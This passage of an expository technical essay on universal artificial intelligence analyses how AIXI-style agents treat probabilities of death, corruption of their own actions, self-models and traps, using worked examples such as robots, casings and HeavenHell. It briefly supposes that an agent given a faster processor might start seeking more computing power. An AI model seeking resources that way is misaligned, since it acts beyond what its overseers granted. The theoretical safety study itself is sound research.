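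Suppose the risk in $\mu$ is 1 per cent per step and the two hypotheses start with equal weights. After 500 steps, the weight of $\mu$ relative to $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ has fallen to about 0.7 per cent, which is also the robot's chance of surviving 500 climbs over the rail. The agent is then more than 99 per cent sure that it is safe. Martin and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along the history it experiences, whatever the true risk.

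This is valid Bayesian reasoning. If half of all agents lived in the risky world and half in the safe one, more than 99 per cent of those still alive after 500 steps would be in the safe world. But an agent that *is* in the risky world becomes more confident that it is in the safe one each time it survives by luck, and further experience can't correct that belief.

The opposite happens on the cliff, because the agent never jumps and so never tests whether jumping is fatal, just as the agent with the dogmatic prior never tests lever B. AIXI can therefore become certain that it will survive if it goes on as before, even if that is dangerous, while still believing that a jump could kill it.

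### Missing probability as ignorance

In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter questioned in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match an agent's chance of dying. A hypothesis that stops predicting may just be a defective predictor. On this view, the missing probability represents ignorance of what comes next.

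They therefore replace the single defective distribution with a *credal set*, which contains every proper probability distribution that can be made by assigning the missing probability. The agent evaluates each policy using the distribution in this set that gives the lowest expected result. This calculation is a Choquet integral, a way of averaging that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1. The agent is pessimistic, much like the infra-Bayesian agent in the trap bandit, but only about the part its hypothesis leaves unspecified.

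The two interpretations differ when the lowest possible reward isn't 0. When it is 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death, so the standard value of AIXI's policies is a special case of the new definition.

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with an environment they call "perilous". Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a probability of ½ that no percept follows. The discount weights are $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$. If missing percepts mean death, always taking action 2 has the value

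$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac23 ,$$

while always taking action 1 has the value 1. If they mean ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 on every step, since the environment has no lower reward. The agent is then sure of at least 1 per step and gets 1 more on each step before the predictions stop, so the value of always taking action 2 rises to $1 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac43$.

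A third option is Solomonoff's normalization, which rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Applying it to this environment makes the danger disappear.

| Interpretation of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | ⅔ |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4⁄3 |
| Normalization | 1 | 2 |

An agent choosing between these two policies should take action 1 if the missing probability means death and action 2 under the other two interpretations. The agent can't tell from its percepts which interpretation is right, because all three make the same predictions about everything it could observe while it is still receiving percepts.

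The pessimistic interpretation also removes the reversal in the cliff example. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation after a jump gives −1 forever, so jumping is worth −1 and staying is worth −0.3. Shifting all the rewards now shifts the worst case too, so the ranking no longer depends on where the designers put the zero.

Wyeth and Hutter find that their value function is also easier to approximate than the death-based one in some cases with negative rewards, though this doesn't improve the best known approximation of AIXI. They describe their analysis as exploratory and concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. An agent that assumed something better could have equally consistent preferences and might well jump.

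## Models of an agent that is part of its environment

AIXI can learn a lot about the machine it runs on without concluding that damage to this machine would change its later choices. In 2024 Wyeth proposed a small change that lets AIXI learn something equivalent to that conclusion. The change affects only what the agent counts as its own past actions, and leaves its prior and rewards the same.

### Recomputing past choices

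AIXI's definition specifies what it does after every history it could have produced, but not what it should do after a history containing an action it would never have chosen, such as one caused by somebody sticking an electrode into its processor. Wyeth calls this interference *action corruption*. By the usual convention, AIXI takes the recorded actions as given and plans as well as it can from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. The friend's mistakes show how the game responds to bad moves, but reveal nothing about its rules for making moves.

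In a hypothetical example, a robot is holding a cup when an engineer sends a weak current through its processor. The robot's hand opens and the cup falls. The record contains the action "open" followed by a falling cup. AIXI would predict that the cup falls after this action, so it learns nothing about the current.

Wyeth's version ignores the recorded actions. It goes back over the percepts and works out what it would have chosen at each step,

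$$a^*_k = \pi(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{k-1}e_{k-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is AIXI's policy with a fixed rule for breaking ties. It then plans as if it had taken these actions. In the example, it works out that it would have chosen "hold", but its camera shows the hand opening. It has to explain the mismatch, and the current is a good candidate.

Wyeth proves that this agent treats interference as a law of its environment. Let $f(a' \mid h, a)$ be the probability that the hardware carries out action $a'$ when the policy has chosen $a$. Write $\mu_f$ for the environment that receives the chosen action, corrupts it according to $f$, and then responds as $\mu$ would. Let $\pi_{\text{off}}$ be the new policy, and $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$ what a machine with faulty hardware does when it runs this policy. Then for every sequence of percepts,

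$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t},\,e_{1:t}) \;=\; \mu_f^{\pi}(a^*_{1:t},\,e_{1:t}).$$

In words, the new agent with faulty hardware in $\mu$ is exactly as likely to see these percepts as a healthy AIXI in $\mu_f$. The proof is short. On both sides, the policy chooses $a^*_k$, $f$ turns this into what the hardware does, and $\mu$ responds. The new agent's choices depend only on the percepts, so whatever the hardware did earlier can't affect them in any other way. It follows that

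$$V_\mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\pi}.$$

Wyeth concludes that the new agent deals optimally with any computable corruption. This is right if "optimally" means relative to the agent's prior, as it does for AIXI. The right-hand side is the value that AIXI reaches in $\mu_f$, which may be far below what an agent that knew $\mu_f$ could get. The theorem turns damage to the agent into an ordinary trap, so AIXI's difficulties with such traps remain.

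### From a weak current to an anvil

Suppose the engineer repeats the test ten times, and each time the robot would have held on but sees its hand open. One hypothesis is that the current opens the hand, and another is that the hand fails at random on 1 per cent of all steps and the current is irrelevant. The ten tests favor the first hypothesis by a factor of $100^{10} = 10^{20}$. Even if it started out a billion times less probable than the second, it is now $10^{11}$ times more probable. For standard AIXI the tests favor neither, because the action is recorded as "open" each time and both hypotheses predict that an open hand drops the cup.

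Once the agent has learned how physical interference changes its actions, the simplest law that fits its data may also imply that an anvil crushing its processor would corrupt every later action. In the casing example from the previous section, an agent behind the barrier leaves the casing closed if it gives a weight above ⅓ to the possibility that a short circuit would take control away from it. Harmless tests can raise the weight above this threshold. The agent then acts as though its choices depended on its processor, although it still can't represent that idea.

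Wyeth's argument assumes that somebody has built a very good physical approximation of AIXI. It also requires engineers to teach the agent about the physical world and tamper with its processor harmlessly before they give it powerful motors. The agent's percepts must show its own actions, since a robot that can't see or feel its hand has no mismatch to explain.

Wyeth thinks that while its hardware works, the agent is unlikely to decide that its choices never have any effect and that it is only watching, even if physics determines everything its processor does. Predicting the agent's actions from the physics of its processor is very hard, whereas the agent can compute $a^*_k$ exactly. The hypothesis that its choices determine its actions therefore gives better predictions, except when somebody is interfering.

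This fails if the agent's choices are only approximate. Suppose engineers give the robot a faster processor. When it recomputes its old choices, it may find better ones, and the differences look like corruption. Wyeth notes that the robot might conclude that more computing power prevents corruption and start to seek more of that power, though he couldn't prove this. A commenter pointed out that upgrades are harder to reason about than damage, because an agent can simulate a weaker version of itself but not a much stronger one.

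The robot's inference from small to large interference also depends on its prior, because the harmless tests don't settle it. The law "weak currents open the hand, but a short circuit does nothing" fits the ten tests as well as the law without the exception. If the exception adds 10 bits to the shortest program, the law with the exception starts with about a thousandth of the other law's weight. That difference is enough for the robot to leave the casing closed, but the exception might add far fewer bits in a different programming language. Some dangers also have no harmless version that engineers could use to teach the robot.

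### One distribution for actions and percepts

A more direct approach is to let the agent's hypotheses predict its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analyze this approach in their paper on embeddedness failures, and call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Each hypothesis $\lambda$ is now a probability distribution over whole histories. With $\rho$ for the universal mixture of these distributions, the weight of $\lambda$ once the agent has chosen action $a_t$ is

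$$w_\lambda(h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{w_\lambda\,\lambda(h_{<t}a_t)}{\rho(h_{<t}a_t)} .$$

AIXI's weights change only when a percept arrives, but in these models they also change when the agent acts, so an action can be evidence about the world. Joint AIXI picks the policy with the highest value under the predictions $\rho(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$.

This can change what the agent does even without damage. Suppose a robot wakes up in a room that is equally likely to be dry or flooded. In a dry room it gets a reward of 1 whether it stays or leaves. In a flooded room it gets 0 if it stays and 0.2 if it leaves. The robot also believes that damp affects its processor, making it stay with probability 0.9 in a dry room and leave with probability 0.9 in a flooded one.

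| | Staying | Leaving |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Joint AIXI | 0.9 | 0.28 |

AIXI leaves because leaving can only help, whereas Joint AIXI stays because staying would be a good sign about the room. Joint AIXI's reasoning is characteristic of evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by what they indicate, while causal decision theory ranks them by what they cause. If the robot's planning determines what it does, rather than the damp, then staying indicates nothing about the room and only lowers the robot's expected reward.

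Joint AIXI also has trouble learning. Like AIXI, it lies outside its own hypothesis class. The usual convergence theorems require some hypothesis in the class to describe the data, but there may be none that describes joint AIXI's actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

They show that the joint mixture can then fail in about the simplest environment there is, where the reward on each step is 1 if the agent's action was 1 and 0 if it was 0. The proof adapts a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about bit sequences in which every second bit copies the one before it. For some such sequences, the universal distribution's probability for the copied bit keeps falling below a fixed number less than 1. If we read the first bit of each pair as an action and the second as a reward, we get a sequence of actions for which

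$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\rho(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k) \to 0 .$$

For instance, if the probability were 0.9 on a hundred of the steps, those steps alone would reduce the product to about 0.00003. For AIXI's mixture $\xi$, but not for joint AIXI's, the product is guaranteed not to fall below the prior weight of the copying environment, because that environment predicts every reward correctly whatever the actions are.

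Rescaling the mixture by Solomonoff's normalization largely repairs this. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled mixture learns to predict the next percept in any deterministic environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. Its probability for the right reward approaches 1, so the original mixture must give the wrong reward very little probability compared with the right one. The rest of the original mixture's probability is on no percept coming at all. If we interpret that as death, then the probability of death under joint AIXI's mixture does not converge to zero on the adversary's sequence.

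This failure has limited implications, because the harmful action sequence is incomputable and joint AIXI might never produce anything like it. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. They also don't know whether the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, though they doubt it does. The positive result covers only the actions the agent takes, so it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of what would follow from an action the agent avoids.

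### An oracle for agents that contain themselves

If the agent lies outside its hypothesis class, we can try to enlarge the class using a *reflective oracle*, an idealized device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where the program may consult the same oracle. When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle can answer at random. This prevents a contradiction when a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than ½, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers with a fair coin toss, the program outputs 1 with probability ½, so the random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that such oracles exist. A version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle belongs to its own hypothesis class, and so do worlds that contain other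 agents of the same kind.

But there is more than one reflective oracle, and nobody has found a reason to prefer any of them. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer as if the program always produced an output, so it may treat the probability of a 1 as anything from 0.3 to 0.5. Two agents with the same prior but different oracles can therefore expect different rewards from the same action, which adds to the arbitrary choices AIXI already depends on. The oracle also assigns to outputs the missing probability that the previous section interpreted as death or ignorance, so a hypothesis that stops predicting no longer represents either.

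Wyeth and Hutter still consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. One reflective oracle is limit computable, so a program with access to random bits can approximate the agent ever more closely. No one has shown this for AIXI without allowing an error $\varepsilon$. But the agent has unlimited computation, and it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further and counts reflective AIXI among the agents that remain separate from their environment. Such an agent can reason about a world full of agents like itself, but it treats its own policy as outside that world.

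### Predicting oneself as part of a universe

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines joint prediction with an enlarged hypothesis class. Its hypotheses are *universes*, which generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates its beliefs on both, as joint AIXI does. The paper defines the *embedded best response* as the policy with the highest value under the resulting predictions.

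This agent differs from an ordinary Bayesian one only if its prior assumes a connection between its own policy and the rest of the world. The paper proves that if the prior treats the two as independent, the agent behaves exactly like one behind the Cartesian barrier. The main case in which they aren't independent is a world that contains similar agents.

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. One agent thinks that its opponent is an exact copy of itself with probability $c$, and otherwise a stranger who cooperates with probability $p$ whatever the agent does. Its expected payoff is $2c + 2p(1-c)$ if it cooperates and $c + (1+2p)(1-c)$ if it defects. The first exceeds the second by $2c-1$, so the agent cooperates if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.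 An agent behind the barrier assumes that its choice is no evidence about its opponent's, so it always defects.

The agents may have to discover that they are copies. In the paper's example, they play repeatedly but care only about the current round, and they start with a probability $\alpha$ that the opponent is a copy. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy defects for $k$ rounds against a defector. A copy of a defector certainly defects, while a stranger does so with probability $m_k$, so after $k$ rounds of mutual defection, $c$ exceeds ½ if

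$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} > m_k .$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agents cooperate only once $m_k$ falls below 0.111. If 5 per cent of possible policies always defect and the rest act like coin tosses, this happens after four rounds, and both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If 20 per cent always defect, $m_k$ never falls below 0.2 and the agents defect forever. The paper argues that Occam's razor supports a high $\alpha$, because a world with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as a world with two different ones.

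All this requires that the true universe, including the agents, belongs to the class. The paper extends reflective oracles to this setting and introduces an alternative called the *reflective universal inductor*. In this alternative, the oracle answers queries about the predictions of the agents' universal mixture, which averages over programs that consult the same oracle. The paper proves that a self-consistent inductor of this kind exists. Each program must compute in advance how many queries it will make before producing its next bit, which limits how far ahead an agent can plan.

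| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What programs can ask | how likely some program is to output 1 | how likely the mixture thinks the next bit is |
| Programs that never answer | the oracle assigns their missing probability | their probability stays missing |
| Priors | can differ between agents | the same for all agents |
| Planning | unlimited | a finite number of steps |

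The inductor avoids one arbitrary choice, but the paper leaves open whether there is only one inductor for a given prior.

### Why a self-model may not enter the plan

These universes can describe a processor that chooses badly after a short circuit, but the embedded best response ignores the agent's predictions of its own actions, as the paper points out. It still maximizes over every later action, and so does joint AIXI. In the casing example, suppose the world would still respond to good actions after the short circuit. Both agents then value opening the casing at 0.82 and open it, because they plan as if they would act well afterwards, even if they correctly predict that they will act badly.

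*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also studies agents that use these predictions. A *k-step planner* maximizes over its next $k$ actions and assumes that it will then behave as its self-model predicts. A one-step planner therefore gets the embedded agent's answer of 0.76 for opening the casing, and leaves it closed. If the agent discounts geometrically and its reward per step is steady at 0.80 with a working processor and 0.20 with a damaged one, a longer planner values opening the casing at

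$$0.82 - 0.06\,\gamma^{k-1} .$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that plans more than about 110 steps ahead opens the casing. Planning further makes the agent perform worse here because the agent assumes it will choose well on more of the steps that a damaged processor would control.

This conflicts with how the paper obtains optimal behavior. One-step planners converge to unlimited planning only under an extra condition, which the paper shows does not hold for universal mixtures. The paper avoids this problem by letting $k$ grow without limit, which eventually brings back the assumption that the agent will always choose well.

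A short-sighted planner is safe only if its self-model correctly predicts the effects of a short circuit. If the planner has never had a short circuit, that prediction comes from its prior or from what it has inferred about similar machines.

### What the equilibrium results promise

The paper's convergence theorem has the same form as earlier ones. If the true universe belongs to the class, then with probability 1 the agent's predictions of its own actions and percepts become accurate along the history that occurs. The paper derives from this that a group of such agents eventually reaches an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, and its beliefs about what will happen are approximately correct as long as all the agents keep acting as they do.

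The paper also proves that in repeated games where the agents know their rewards and see each other's actions, agents that share one mixture come close to an *embedded equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, the agents agree on what it would mean for the others if one of them deviated. Mutual cooperation between copies can be an embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes the others' policies as fixed.

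In general environments, with private observations and unknown rewards, this result guarantees almost nothing, because the paper proves that any deterministic policies form a subjective embedded equilibrium for suitable beliefs. An agent in the yard that walks into the pit can satisfy the definition if it believed that the other direction also led to a pit. It expected no reward either way, and nothing it observes will contradict its belief about the other direction. As with the dogmatic prior, the agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can be arbitrarily wrong. The paper concludes that accurate prediction isn't enough and that agents need robust exploration, which may kill them in an environment with traps.

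The equilibrium theorems also assume that the agents keep following their planning rule. The hypothesis class can include a universe in which an agent's processor fails, but after the failure that agent no longer chooses best responses. Its mixture, as mathematically defined, would still converge, but the damaged processor would no longer be computing it.

### Is there a best policy for an embedded agent?

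We find the informed optimum $V_\mu^*$ by holding the environment fixed and varying the policy. We can't do this with a universe, because it already includes what the agent does, so it has only one value. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* observes that changing an agent's prior or its way of planning also changes the true universe. So before we can ask whether the agent did as well as possible, we have to say what else would have been different if it had acted differently.

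In the game between two copies, the best policy depends on whether changing one agent's policy also changes its copy's. If we change one agent's policy and its copy still cooperates, defection yields 3 and cooperation yields 2. If the same change affects both copies, defection yields 1 and cooperation yields 2. The definition of an embedded equilibrium therefore includes a probability distribution that specifies how the agents' policies depend on one another. Someone has to supply this distribution, and optimality is relative to it.

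Damage causes a similar ambiguity. Suppose the robot has short-circuited its processor, and the value of its future is now 0.20. Asymptotic optimality compares the robot with an informed agent that continues from the same history. If the informed agent can choose freely, it gets 0.80, and the robot falls short by 0.60 forever. If the informed agent has to use the damaged processor, it may do no better than the robot, which then counts as optimal. The verdict depends on whether we put the processor on the agent's side of the barrier or the environment's.

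We could instead compare the programs that designers might load into the machine at the start, whatever the world does to them afterwards. In the casing example, a program that opens the casing is worth 0.76 and one that leaves it closed is worth 0.80, without assuming that the program survives. This makes sense for designers choosing a program, but it doesn't specify what the program should do after the world has altered it. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in this direction in 2012 with a model in which the agent is just a set of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Wyeth suspects that the requirements for such a theory may not be precise enough to determine a unique one.

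### HeavenHell with a perfect self-model

Suppose all of these difficulties were solved, and an agent knew its own program, knew which processor ran it, and correctly predicted what it would do in any condition. It could still face two switches, one that protects its processor and leads to a reward of 1 on every step, and another that erases its memory and leads to a reward of 0 forever. The agent has to press one immediately, and nothing it can observe shows which is which.

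This is HeavenHell, with hell located in the agent's own hardware. The impossibility proof applies unchanged, because it makes no assumption about how the agent chooses or what it knows about itself. The agent understands what erasing its memory would do, but it also needs to know which switch to avoid.

Coupled beliefs can make the agent more confident without giving it more information. Suppose its prior gives a weight of 0.45 to each of the two universes in which it presses the safe switch, and 0.05 to each of the two in which it presses the fatal one. If it considers pressing the left switch, the probability that the left switch is safe becomes $0.45/0.50 = 0.9$. If it considers the right switch, the same calculation gives 0.9 for that one, although only one of the switches is safe. According to the paper, embedded agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in. Here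 that would be a mistake if somebody had wired the switches without regard to the agent's program.

An agent's own inclination would be evidence about the switches if the two were really connected. For example, designers who knew the wiring might have given the agent an inclination towards the safe switch, much as evolution gave animals a fear of heights. An agent that models itself as part of the world could use this evidence, but an agent behind the barrier has no way to treat its own policy as evidence. The information would still come from the designers, though, and the class of all computable universes also contains worlds in which the same inclination is fatal.

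A richer class of hypotheses also contains more traps. AIXI can already consider hypotheses in which an untried action ends all reward. An agent with a self-model can also consider hypotheses in which the action slows its processor, rewrites its goals or stops it from learning. If it has never taken the action, it still can't rule out any of these effects from its history.
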